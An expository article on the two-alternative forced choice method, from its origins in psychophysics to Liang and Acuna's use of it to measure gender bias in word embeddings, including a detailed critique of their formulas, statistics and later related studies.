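# Measuring Bias in AI Models with the Two-Alternative Forced Choice Task

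## Forced choices and psychometric curves in human perception research

The two-alternative forced choice task (2AFC) measures perception through choices. An observer must pick one of two answers on each of many short trials, while the experimenter changes the stimulus in small, known steps. A curve fitted to the answers shows at which step the observer switches from one answer to the other, and how abruptly. The method belongs to psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates measurable properties of a stimulus, such as weight or brightness, to what an observer perceives.

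More recently, researchers have given versions of the task to AI systems, including word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), image classifiers and models that process speech. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, proposed it as a general way to detect bias in models too complex to inspect directly. If a model switches answers at a point other than the middle of the scale, the experimenter interprets this as bias. That interpretation rests on two assumptions from experiments on people: that the middle of the scale is neutral and that a model has something like the noise in human perception.

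### From reported sensations to forced answers

Gustav Fechner, who trained as a physicist, set out the programme of psychophysics in 1860. Sensations are private and nobody can measure them directly, as Wozniak explains in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik* (1999), so Fechner asked how much the stimulus's physical energy must increase to strengthen the sensation by a given step. He dated this idea to 22 October 1850 and spent the next ten years studying lifted weights, brightness, and distances seen or felt on the skin. Fechner argued in *Elements of Psychophysics* that his methods were more fundamental than any law he had found with them, since they would still work where the law failed.

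Fechner held that people can judge whether one sensation is stronger than, weaker than or equal to another, but not "how many times" stronger it is (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, 2019). For example, someone who lifts two weights can say that the second feels heavier, but few people could say with any confidence that it feels 1.3 times as heavy.

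Fechner deserves only partial credit for the forced choice, which is also often attributed to him. He first required observers to answer "heavier" or "lighter" on every trial. He later discarded all those experiments and let observers report that two weights felt the same, counting each undecided answer as half right and half wrong.

Better evidence for forcing an answer came in 1885 from *On Small Differences in Sensation*, by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow. They pressed a weight on the subject's fingertip and changed the pressure slightly, either up and then down or down and then up, using a shuffled pack of cards to decide the order. The subject had to say which order it was and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Peirce chose 0 on 706 of 1,125 trials and was right on 62% of those 706. Jastrow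 chose 0 on 1,123 of 1,975 trials and was right on 70% of those. Guessing would have given 50%. If they had been allowed to answer "I can't tell", they would have lost this information about what their fingers could detect.

Seven years later, in *The Psychophysics of Movement*, Cattell and Fullerton concluded from more than 20,000 judgments that it is better not to let the observer answer "doubtful". They also found that the people who thought they could perceive the smallest differences tended to be the worst observers. A person's confidence tracked their own accuracy fairly well, but it was useless for comparing one person with another.

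F. M. Urban named the curve the "psychometric function" in 1908, by analogy with the function that gives the probability of dying at each age. Urban still allowed three answers, including "undecided." Most laboratories dropped the undecided answer only when signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise, took hold after the 1950s. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana criticize this change, arguing that telling undecided observers to guess distorts both the position and the steepness of the curve, and that Fechner's method of splitting undecided answers equally between the other two does too.

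### A face experiment from trial to curve

In *The discrimination of facial sex in developmental prosopagnosia*, Marsh, Biotti and colleagues (2019) tested whether people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces also have trouble telling whether a face is male or female. Their experiment is a good example because it is typical.

Marsh and colleagues averaged 16 photographs of men into one male face and 16 photographs of women into one female face. These two averages are the cues, the endpoints of the scale. Software then blended them into a continuum, an ordered series of faces from one cue to the other. The mixing parameter, α, is the share of the second cue, here the female face, so a face at α = 0.3 is 30% female and 70% male. The team used seven blends, from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and showed each face through an oval window that hid the hair and jawline.

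In each trial, the participant saw a cross, then a face, then a high-contrast mask, each for 250 milliseconds, and then had to answer "male" or "female". Each of the seven faces appeared 20 times in random order, for a total of 140 trials per person.

Experimenters show each face repeatedly because people do not answer consistently. An observer may call the same face at α = 0.5 "female" on one showing and "male" on the next. Psychophysicists attribute this to noise, meaning that the internal response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to another. Noise gives the graph its slope. Without it, an observer with a fixed boundary would answer "male" to every face below some value of α and "female" to every face above it, and the graph would be a vertical step.

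The raw result for each participant is the share of "female" answers at each of the seven blends. Marsh and colleagues fitted an S-shaped psychometric curve, a cumulative Gaussian, to these shares and took two quantities from it. The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the value of α at which the two answers are equally likely. The slope is the steepness of the curve, which they expressed as one divided by the standard deviation of the underlying bell curve. The 20 typical participants had an average PSE of 0.53 and an average slope of 7.97. The 17 participants with prosopagnosia averaged 0.50 and 5.86. Individuals varied, but an observer who matched a group's averages exactly would give the following percentages of "female" answers.

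| Female share of the face (α) | Typical observer | Observer with prosopagnosia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 1% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 96% |

The values in the prosopagnosia column rise more gradually. The two groups differed statistically in slope but not detectably in PSE, so the people with prosopagnosia placed the boundary between male and female at about the same point but were less precise around it. A single accuracy score would not have separated these two findings.

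Researchers often report precision as a just-noticeable difference (JND) instead of a slope. Liang and Acuna define it as the change in α, centred on the PSE, that moves the probability of choosing the second cue by one half. With Ψ for the psychometric curve, the JND is the value that satisfies

Ψ(PSE + JND/2) − Ψ(PSE − JND/2) = 1/2.

On a symmetrical curve, the JND is the distance between the 25% point and the 75% point. It is about 0.17 for the typical observer above and about 0.23 for the observer with prosopagnosia. A shallow slope means a large JND. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana instead measure only from the PSE to the 75% point, which gives a figure half as large, so a reader should check the definition before comparing JNDs from two papers.

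With a PSE of 0.53, the typical observer answers "female" only 41% of the time at an exactly even blend. Under the rule Liang and Acuna later applied to AI models, a PSE above one half is a bias for the first cue, because the stimulus needs more than half of the second cue to reach a tie. By that rule, ordinary people are slightly biased towards "male". Marsh and colleagues used the PSE only to compare their two groups and did not claim such a bias. This was sensible, since the midpoint of their scale depended on the 32 photographs they chose, the morphing method and a window that removed the hair. To call 0.53 a bias, an experimenter needs to know which PSE counts as "no bias", and the blending procedure does not guarantee that it is 0.5.

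One way to avoid the problem is to compare two conditions on the same continuum. Gray, Guillemin and colleagues (2019), in *Are the facial gender and facial age variants of the composite face*, asked 100 people to judge the upper half of a face, blended as before, while ignoring a lower half that was plainly male or plainly female. The average PSE was 0.49 with a female lower half and 0.57 with a male one. The lower half evidently changed how people judged the upper half, whether or not 0.5 is neutral. When the researchers misaligned the two halves, most of the shift disappeared.

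### Two stimuli or one

Both face experiments showed one face at a time and offered two labels for it, which makes them single-stimulus categorisation tasks. In a strict two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, every trial contains two stimuli, and the observer decides which of them has the property in question. A strict version of the face task would show a face at α = 0.4 beside one at α = 0.6 and ask which looks more female. Many researchers would also call the one-face version 2AFC because the observer has to choose between two labels, but Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, say that this name is incorrect.

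Signal detection theory explains why psychophysicists care about the difference. The theory assumes that each stimulus evokes an internal response of varying strength. An observer who sees a single face and must label it has to compare that response with some cut-off, the criterion, and answer "female" only when the response exceeds it. Performance therefore depends both on the criterion and on sensitivity, which is how far apart the responses to male and female faces lie relative to the noise. Marsh and colleagues separated the two in another task, with these standard formulas:

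d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here a hit is a "female" answer to a female face, a false alarm is a "female" answer to a male face, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is d′ and the criterion is c. If an observer answers "female" to 84% of female faces and 16% of male faces, the z values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2 and c is about 0. A second observer answers "female" more readily, to 93% of female faces and 31% of male faces. The z values are then about +1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is still about 2, but c is about −0.5. A negative c means the observer prefers to answer "female".

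Real observers also shift their criterion. When Marsh and colleagues diluted 40 individual faces with an androgynous average, participants leaned slightly towards "female" for the most diluted faces and slightly towards "male" for the least diluted.

When the observer chooses between two stimuli, the criterion no longer affects the answer. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a teaching page on vision research, explains that the observer compares the two internal responses and picks the larger. A general preference for answering "female" cannot affect the result, because the observer must give that answer to exactly one of the two faces on every trial. Position bias can still occur, such as a tendency to pick the left-hand face or the first of two sounds. Experimenters randomise the order so that this tendency affects both kinds of stimulus equally.

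Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, tested how well the theory describes people by reconstructing observers' decisions over roughly 10,000 trials each. Three observers judged whether a black or a white disk came first, and their choices fitted the simple comparison rule. Nine others picked the brighter of two disks shown side by side, and their choices followed a messier pattern, with more uncertain answers where both internal responses were weak.

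The task's protection against bias is also incomplete. Fechner noticed that the order in which people lifted two weights changed the results, and later researchers have found such order effects even when the order varies at random within a session. Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) found in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* that listeners in supposedly bias-free 2AFC tasks leaned towards whichever answer had been correct on preceding trials, rather than constantly favouring one answer. They estimated that at least 13% of the improvement people showed with practice on one such task came from a reduction in this bias rather than from better hearing.

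Still, these are leaks in a design that mostly works, whereas single-stimulus categorisation has no such protection to begin with. A little algebra, adapted from García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, shows why. Let the average internal response to a face be a + bα, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, and let the observer answer "female" whenever the response exceeds a criterion β. With Φ for the cumulative bell curve, the probability of answering "female" is

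Φ(a + bα − β),

which equals one half where α = (β − a)/b. That value is the PSE. It rises if a falls, meaning that all the faces look more male to the observer. It rises just as much if β goes up by the same amount, meaning that the faces look as they always did and the observer has become reluctant to answer "female". The two curves are identical, and no quantity of further trials of the same kind will tell them apart.

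In the strict version, the probability of picking the second of two faces as the more female one is Φ(b(α₂ − α₁)/√2), which contains neither the criterion β nor a. Strict 2AFC avoids the preference for a label because participants never judge where male ends and female begins. A researcher who wants to locate that boundary has to offer the labels and accept the ambiguity that a label preference introduces. Liang and Acuna made this trade-off, probably without intending to. Their version for AI models, which they call 2AFC, presents one blended stimulus and takes one of two cues as the answer.

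### Several things called bias

The size-weight illusion is a clear example of perceptual bias, a shift in how the stimulus is represented. When two objects have the same mass, people judge the larger one to be lighter. To measure the effect, an experimenter could keep a small box at a fixed weight, vary the weight of a large one, and ask which feels heavier. The PSE, the weight at which the large box feels as heavy as the small one, would be above the small box's true weight. The reference point is not in dispute, because both boxes can be weighed on a scale. A preference for the word "heavier" cannot explain the result, since the observer has to apply it to one of the boxes on every trial, but a habit of picking the small box when in doubt could also produce it.

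Response bias is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the stimulus. Position bias is a form of response bias that favours an answer because of its position. Liang and Acuna use "statistical bias" to mean a gap between the distribution a model estimates and the real distribution of the data. Engineers sometimes introduce statistical bias on purpose to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or represents groups of people, and it is the target of most AI audits.

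A shifted PSE might come from any of these, or from a badly centred continuum. Even when the cause is known, the shift alone does not establish discrimination in a legal or moral sense. Liang and Acuna write that a human judge or some other outside check has to decide whether a bias they detect violates anti-discrimination law. The typical participants in the prosopagnosia study had a PSE of 0.53, which harmed nobody. A face classifier with the same PSE, used for identity checks, might mistake some women for men more often than the reverse, and the harm would depend on what happens to the people it misclassifies.

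## The first adaptation to AI: gendered occupations in word embeddings

Liang and Acuna released their adaptation of the task in 2019 and presented it in January 2020 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Researchers could already test AI models for bias, but each test suited a particular task, dataset or kind of model. Liang and Acuna wanted a single procedure and vocabulary, and they tested theirs mainly on the gender associations of occupations.

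Liang and Acuna first imagined an experiment on people. A participant sees an electrician, recognisable by a blue coat and a voltage meter, whose face and body blend male and female, and guesses the electrician's gender. If the guesses switched from one gender to the other at a point other than the 50/50 blend, that would count as a bias about the occupation. Liang and Acuna thought this would be difficult to do with people, who remember earlier trials and might not find the blended bodies believable, but neither problem arises with a word embedding.

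### How an embedding answers a question

A word embedding stores each word as a vector, here a list of 100 numbers. A training program sets the numbers using a large body of text, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. The vectors capture a good deal of meaning, even though nobody tells the program what any word means. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that words that differ only in gender, such as "brother" and "sister", are always separated by roughly the same vector.

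The usual way to compare two words is to take the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. In a real embedding, it is hard to say whether a similarity of 0.26 is large or small. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that such values "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". A PSE is appealing partly because it seems to express the same information as a percentage of maleness.

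Liang and Acuna put the question in the form "What is the gender of this [manipulated gendered pronoun] electrician?" The cues are the vectors of a female word, c₁, and a male word, c₂. The stimulus is their blend,

s = (1 − α)c₁ + αc₂,

so α is the male share. No English pronoun is partly female and partly male in this way, but in a vector space the blend is simply a point between two words.

An embedding cannot answer questions by itself, so Liang and Acuna added a rule that does. With w for the occupation's vector, each possible answer cᵢ gets the score

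score(cᵢ) = (1 − α) sim(c₁, cᵢ) + α sim(c₂, cᵢ) + sim(w, cᵢ),

and the answer with the higher score wins. The first two terms measure how well the answer fits the pronoun, and the third measures how well it fits the occupation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "electrician" has a similarity of 0.20 to the female word and 0.26 to the male word, and that the two gender words have a similarity of 0.70 to each other. At α = 0.45, the female answer scores 0.55 + 0.315 + 0.20 = 1.065, and the male answer scores 0.385 + 0.45 + 0.26 = 1.095. The answer is therefore "male", even though the pronoun is 55% female.

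### What determines the switching point

The rule is simple enough to solve for the PSE without running any trials. Because every vector has a similarity of 1 to itself, the two scores are equal when

(1 − α) + α sim(c₁, c₂) + sim(w, c₁) = (1 − α) sim(c₁, c₂) + α + sim(w, c₂).

Collecting the terms in α gives

(1 − 2α)(1 − sim(c₁, c₂)) = sim(w, c₂) − sim(w, c₁),

and therefore

PSE = 1/2 + [sim(w, c₁) − sim(w, c₂)] / [2(1 − sim(c₁, c₂))].

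The numerator is an ordinary association difference, which measures how much closer the occupation is to one gender word than to the other. The denominator depends only on the two gender words. The next table keeps the electrician's similarities at 0.20 and 0.26 and changes only the similarity between the gender words.

| Similarity of the two gender words | Denominator | PSE | Answer when the pronoun is wholly female |
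|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | female |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | female |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.10 | male |

"Electrician" is more strongly associated with "male" by the same amount in every row, but the PSE falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and then to −0.10. The last value is outside the range of possible blends, so the rule gives "male" at every blend, even for a "female electrician". This happens whenever the association difference is larger than 1 − sim(c₁, c₂). A researcher who got a PSE of 0.40 with "female" and "male" and 0.30 with "she" and "he" could not conclude that the second pair had revealed a stronger bias, because the two words in that pair might just be more similar to each other.

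For any one pair of gender words, the task therefore ranks occupations in the same order as the difference between their similarities to the two words. The forced choices convert that difference into units of α, at a rate that depends on the words the researcher picks, but add no information about the embedding.

The size of the shift also depends on the weights in the rule, though its direction is the same for any positive weight on the occupation. Liang and Acuna give the occupation the same weight as the whole pronoun. Halving the occupation's weight would move the first PSE in the table from 0.40 to 0.45, and doubling it would move the PSE to 0.30. They do not justify the equal weights, and there is no obvious way to choose better ones. A smaller simplification is that the rule averages two similarities instead of measuring the similarity to the blended vector. With the invented numbers,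 the stricter calculation gives a PSE of about 0.41 instead of 0.40.

Liang and Acuna say they expect to detect perceptual bias, the kind found in the size-weight illusion. In their rule, however, sim(w, cᵢ) gives one answer the same bonus at every α and leaves the representation of the pronoun unchanged, as a response bias would. One could also treat the word "electrician" as part of the stimulus and call the shift perceptual, without changing the algebra.

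The formula puts the PSE at 0.5 when the occupation is equally similar to both gender words. Liang and Acuna take this as the reference point, but equal similarity may not be neutral. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* found that, in word embeddings, the concept of a person is more similar to "man" than to "woman". If "person" had similarities of 0.30 to the female word and 0.32 to the male one, its PSE in the first row of the table would be 0.47. Relative to that value, "person" shares part of the electrician's apparent bias, and an occupation with a PSE of exactly 0.5 leans slightly towards women. More generally, if one gender word is closer than the other to every occupation, all the PSEs shift in the same direction.

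### Retraining as a source of noise

A single embedding always gives the same answer to the same question, so its graph is a vertical step at the PSE, with no slope to measure. Liang and Acuna open their paper with a theory in which an observer receives a noisy version of the stimulus and uses Bayes' rule to infer the original. The scoring rule involves neither noise nor Bayesian inference, so they needed another source of noise.

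They trained 32 embeddings with GloVe, a standard method for building embeddings from counts of which words occur near each other. Each embedding used a different random resample of the English Wikipedia from March 2019. The usual way to resample would have required holding the whole text in memory, so they went through it line by line and included each line a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with an average of one. About 37% of the lines drop out of a given resample, another 37% appear once, and the rest appear at least twice.

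Each embedding's step falls at a slightly different value of α. Suppose the 32 PSEs for "electrician" follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Half the embeddings then yield "male" at α = 0.40, about 27 of the 32 do at 0.45, and about 31 do at 0.50. The share of "male" answers plotted against α forms an S-shaped curve similar to a human participant's.

Its slope has a different meaning, though. In the face experiment by Marsh and colleagues, a shallow slope meant that one person gave inconsistent answers to similar faces. Here it means that embeddings trained on slightly different text switch at different points, even though each embedding is perfectly consistent. The JND is therefore closer to a margin of error for how firmly this body of text fixes the association, and it would probably shrink if the text were longer, even if the association stayed the same.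 It is still useful, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had written that with embeddings they had "no way to observe variation between subjects or between trials", and retraining supplies a version of the variation between subjects. Other ways of getting variable answers from a model would give the JND yet another meaning.

The paper is inconsistent about how to calculate the JND. The formula given earlier makes the JND about 1.35 standard deviations for a normal curve, but the caption to the paper's example curves equates the JND with the standard deviation. In the example above, the JND would be 0.067 by the formula and 0.05 by the caption.

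Liang and Acuna interpret a low JND as high confidence that a bias exists. This is safe only when the word pair stays the same, because the same denominator scales both the PSE's shift from 0.5 and the JND. Suppose the association difference for "electrician" varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the similarity between the gender words barely changes. For the pair with similarity 0.70, the PSE is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the pair with similarity 0.85, it is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second pair has twice the JND, so its bias looks less certain, but both PSEs are two standard deviations from 0.5 and the evidence of bias is equally strong. Dividing the shift by its standard deviation would remove the problem, but the result would no longer be in the units that made the PSE attractive.

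### What the occupations showed

Liang and Acuna ran the task with eight pairs of gendered words: three of pronouns, such as "she" and "he", and five of general or family terms, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son". For "electrician" the PSE fell below 0.5, so the answers switched to "male" before the pronoun was half male. Across all the occupations, PSEs were above 0.5 for those that people tend to think of as female and below 0.5 for those they tend to think of as male.

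"Hairdresser" was strongly biased against men but had a high JND, while "lawyer" was biased against women and had a much lower JND. Both occupations were tested with the same word pairs, so the denominator cannot explain the difference in JND. A plausible reason is that "hairdresser" is a rarer word, so its vector depends on fewer lines of text and changes more when some are left out.

Liang and Acuna compared each occupation's PSE with the proportion of men in that occupation, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They report a correlation of 0.368 (p = 0.049), but give it as 0.39 in their discussion section without explaining the difference. The p-value is consistent with about 29 occupations, and with so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.65. The data therefore only barely support a link between the PSE and the workforce.

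The sign of the correlation also looks wrong. In the paper's figures, α is the male share and a PSE to the left of 0.5 is a bias against women. Occupations with many men should therefore have low PSEs, so the correlation with men's share should be negative. If the printed sign were right, the embeddings would tend to associate mostly male occupations with women, which would contradict the paper's findings about electricians. Most likely, Liang and Acuna calculated the correlation with women's share, or measured the PSE as a percentage of femaleness, and then described it the other way round. The caption to the figure of occupations is consistent with such a mix-up, since it describes the PSE as a percentage of "maleness" or "femaleness".

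They also found that the JND correlates at 0.401 (p = 0.031) with the standard deviation of men's share, which they do not define. If it is the usual √(s(1 − s)), where s is men's share, it is largest when an occupation is evenly split. The result would then mean that retrained embeddings tend to differ more on mixed occupations. "Hairdresser", which has mostly female workers and a high JND, would be an exception.

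### A stronger result from a simpler test

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already made a similar comparison with the same government statistics and found a correlation of 0.90. Their main test copies the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". It replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. For occupations they used a variant that gives each word w the score

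[mean sim(w, A) − mean sim(w, B)] / standard deviation of sim(w, x) over all x in A and B,

where A is a set of eight female words and B a set of eight male ones. They then checked whether the score predicts the percentage of women in the occupation.

This is also an association difference divided by something, as in the PSE formula. The main differences lie elsewhere:

| | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Liang and Acuna |
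|---|---|---|
| Training text | Common Crawl (web pages), 840 billion words and symbols | English Wikipedia |
| Numbers per word | 300 | 100 |
| Gender words | eight per gender, averaged | eight pairs, tested one at a time |
| Occupations | 50 | about 29, judging by the p-value |
| Correlation with the workforce | 0.90 | 0.37 or 0.39 |

For a single word pair, the PSE is the association difference, rescaled and shifted. Neither change affects the size of a correlation, so the forced-choice procedure cannot have weakened the result. The weaker correlation must come from the training text, the smaller vectors, the choice of occupations or the handling of the gender words.

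Liang and Acuna blame the gender words, at least partly. They see an advantage in needing only "woman" and "man", whereas they say the earlier test needs sets of female and male names. For occupations, the earlier test actually used words such as "sister" and "he". They suggest that averaging the PSEs from several pairs of gender words might raise the correlation, but think this unlikely because the PSEs are so widely scattered.

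Some of that scatter probably comes from the denominator, since eight pairs with different similarities would give eight different PSEs even if the occupation leaned equally in all of them. Averaging the PSEs would then give the most weight to the pairs whose words are most alike. The mean of the three PSEs in the earlier table is 0.20, and two thirds of its distance from 0.5 comes from the pair with a similarity of 0.95. Averaging the similarities before dividing would be better, and is close to what Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did.

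A match with employment figures is also debatable evidence of bias. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the gender split of occupations "veridical" information, meaning that the embedding has picked up a true fact about the workforce, and reserve "prejudice" for harmful biases. A high correlation shows that a test measures gender associations accurately, but not whether those associations are unfair. Liang and Acuna add that a bias could exist even if it bore no relation to employment. That is true, but it means that a poor correlation would hardly count against their method, even though a good one would count in its favour.

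They also ran the task with a single pair of cues, "love" and "hate". "Teacher" leaned furthest towards "love", with a low JND, and "examiner" leaned furthest towards "hate". They found these results intuitive but had no outside data to compare them with, and hoped to use a survey on trust in occupations later.

Two properties of word embeddings could distort this result. Liang and Acuna took "examiner" to mean a medical examiner, who investigates deaths, but an embedding combines every use of a word in one vector, so the vector for "examiner" also reflects people who mark exams or review patents. Words with opposite meanings also tend to appear in similar sentences. If that makes the vectors for "love" and "hate" very similar, the denominator is small and slight differences between occupations produce large shifts in the PSE.

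### Searching for inputs that produce an answer

In the forced-choice task, the experimenter chooses the stimuli and observes the answers. Liang and Acuna also proposed a companion method that starts with an answer and finds which inputs tend to produce it. They applied it to sentiment analysis, in which a program classifies text as positive or negative.

The researchers trained a small neural network on 25,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They represented each review as the average of its words' 100-dimensional vectors. Given a random positive review and a random negative one, the trained network would rank the positive one higher about 95% of the time.

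The next step was to find the points that the network would classify as positive. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | positive) ∝ p(positive | s) p(s),

where s is an input and p(s) is how plausible that input is to begin with. (The equation in the paper has the probability of the answer where p(s) should be, apparently a misprint.) A space with 100 dimensions is far too large to search exhaustively, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores it by a guided random walk. The program proposes a move from the current point to another and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favours more probable points. Over many steps, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Liang and Acuna discarded the first 10,000 steps and kept the next 10,000.

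They then measured how far individual words lay from these sampled points. Across 6,789 words from a sentiment dictionary, positive words tended to be closer to the "positive" points, with a correlation of −0.4 between positivity and distance. The distances hardly varied, with "wonderful" at 0.489 and "dreadfully" at 0.513. "Devilish", which the dictionary lists as negative, was the third closest word.

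Female names and words for female relatives were significantly further from the positive points than male ones. Liang and Acuna call the result relatively minor because the embeddings came from film reviews. They compared these words only with the positive points. If female names were further from the negative points too, the result would be weak evidence of a difference in sentiment. Researchers also cannot read an example of what the network treats as positive. Countless combinations of words have the same average, so a sampled point cannot be turned back into a review.

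Later work applied the idea to systems whose inputs people can read. Psychologists had already used this kind of sampling with human participants. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) applied it to large language models, using the model's answers as steps in the sampling process. They found this considerably more efficient than prompting the model for examples.

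### How general the method is

Liang and Acuna wanted their framework to be coherent across datasets, tasks and algorithms, but they give little evidence that it is. They tried the forced-choice task on one type of embedding, with gender words and a single love-hate pair, and said they believed other embeddings would give similar results. For the sentiment classifier they switched to the sampling method, so they never report a PSE from a second kind of model. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, whose test Liang and Acuna considered too specific, had repeated all their experiments on a second embedding built with a different algorithm and different text. The gender associations of occupations in the two embeddings correlated at 0.88.

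The experiments also needed more access than the phrase "black box" suggests. The scoring rule uses the model's vectors, the JND required training the model 32 times, and the particular sampler used here calculates how the network's output changes with small changes to its input. An outside auditor of a commercial system can rarely do any of these things. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for existing bias measures in general, since companies increasingly keep their models' embeddings private. Only the basic form of the task, a question with two permitted answers, is easy to use on such systems.

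A finding of bias can quickly go out of date. About a year before writing their paper, Liang and Acuna had reproduced gender biases in the embedding supplied with spaCy, a popular language-processing package, but they could not find these biases in a newer version. They took this as a sign that software companies had come to regard such biases as unacceptable, though a change in the training text could also explain the result.

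Liang and Acuna's paper has had a modest direct influence, with ten citations listed in the University of Colorado's record. Several later studies use parts of the same approach, but they may not have taken them from this paper.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) measures gender associations in language models without a continuum. It compares the log-odds that the model continues a prompt with a female rather than a male pronoun when the prompt contains a stereotyped concept and when it contains a matched control. The difference is the bias. On a logistic psychometric curve with steepness b and male share α, adding δ to the log-odds of "female" raises the PSE by δ/b, so the two measures describe the same shift in different units. The control prompt provides a reference point from the model's own behaviour. In an embedding, the PSE for "person" could serve as this reference point and be subtracted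 from the PSE for "electrician".

*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) gives the employment figures a larger role. It examines the fictional workers that four language models created for 41 occupations and treats any departure from the US workforce as a distortion. For instance, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points on average, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. A model that matched the workforce exactly would be unbiased by this standard but biased for almost every occupation by Liang and Acuna's, because they treat an even gender balance as neutral and use employment data only to check that the measurement works.

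Other researchers have used the forced choice with pictures instead of words. The toolkit in *Picturing Perceptions* (2026) shows two faces side by side on each of 68 trials, to both people and OpenAI's GPT-5, and tests for bias about earnings. This is a forced choice between two stimuli in the strict sense, but the faces aren't blended, so there is no PSE. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) create a continuum by applying the same formula, (1 − α)c₁ + αc₂, to the embeddings of two text prompts. An image generator turns each blend into pictures, and bias is defined as PSE − 0.5. They also show the pictures to people, so they can compare a classifier's switching point with a human one as well as with the midpoint.

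## Choosing the question and building the stimuli

A researcher can use the same series of faces, blended from male to female, to measure where a model switches from answering "male" to "female" or to test whether an electrician's uniform shifts that point. Interpreting a single switching point requires an outside reference, but the uniform experiment compares the model's switching points with and without the uniform.

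A little algebra shows what the comparison removes. With an internal response of a + bα and a criterion of β, the PSE is (β − a)/b, as before. Suppose the uniform lowers the response to every face by δ. The PSE rises to (β − a + δ)/b, and the difference between the two PSEs is

δ/b.

Both β and a cancel out, because a general reluctance to answer "female", or a set of faces that all look too male, affects both curves equally. The composite-face experiment by Gray and colleagues worked this way, using male and female lower halves.

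The uniform might change the criterion instead of the response, which would produce the same shift. The shift also depends on b, so researchers cannot directly compare shifts measured on different continua.

*Looking the Part* (Freeman, Penner and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment on people. The researchers generated 16 faces, varied each in 13 steps from White to Black, and dressed them as businesspeople or janitors. Thirty-four students categorised each face as White or Black. Moving from the White end of the continuum to the Black end changed the log-odds of a "Black" answer by 13.47, and swapping the business clothes for a janitor's changed them by 0.18. Dividing the second number by the first gives a PSE shift of about 0.013 of the continuum, or a sixth of one step. The effect of clothing was statistically significant but small, about four percentage points in the middle of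 the continuum and almost nothing at the ends.

The students also called the exactly mixed face Black 60–70% of the time, which puts the PSE at roughly 0.44 to 0.47. A single curve with 0.5 as the reference point would have shown a "bias" two to five times as large as the effect of the clothes. Freeman and colleagues attribute this shift to a habit of assigning people of mixed heritage to the lower-status group. The face software could also have caused it, because nobody had examined how well its dimensions represent the US population, as they acknowledge. The effect of the clothes does not depend on which explanation is right.

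In that experiment, each participant saw each face in only one outfit. If a model receives each picture in a fresh query, earlier pictures can't affect its answer, so a researcher can show it every face in both outfits and compare the answers pair by pair. The outfits should differ as little as possible except in what they signify. If the suit is dark and the janitor's shirt is pale, brightness alone might shift the PSE. Adding faces in plain clothes would show which outfit has the effect.

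A single curve is still useful when the boundary itself matters, as in software that labels people's photographs as male or female. It is also useful for comparing two observers on the same stimuli.

### Blending pictures and voices

The simplest way to blend two pictures is to mix their pixels in the proportions 1 − α and α. RichardWebster, Dulay and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical-Score*, did this with computer models of everyday objects. If two objects barely overlap, one fades out while the other fades in, and no intermediate object appears. The researchers therefore kept the pairs with the highest ratio of shared area to total area covered. They also removed the colour and blurred the images, but some sequences still blended badly.

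Face-morphing software improves on this by matching points on the two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and moving them to intermediate positions before it mixes the pixels. The endpoints are real photographs, and the researcher knows exactly what went into each blend. However, hair, glasses and teeth with no counterpart in the other photograph can leave ghostly traces. Mixing also smooths the skin, so the middle faces tend to look softer than the endpoints.

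An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture. A list halfway between two others usually produces one complete face, without the ghosting that comes from overlaying two faces. But moving from one list to the other changes every feature that differs between the two faces. If the generator was trained on photographs in which women smile more than men, moving from "man" to "woman" may also add a smile.

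The steps can also be uneven. According to *DiffMorpher* (2023), the first attempts to morph images with diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, produced abrupt changes between neighbouring images. Older generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs) gave smoother transitions. *IMPUS* (2023) chooses points along the path so that the steps look equal.

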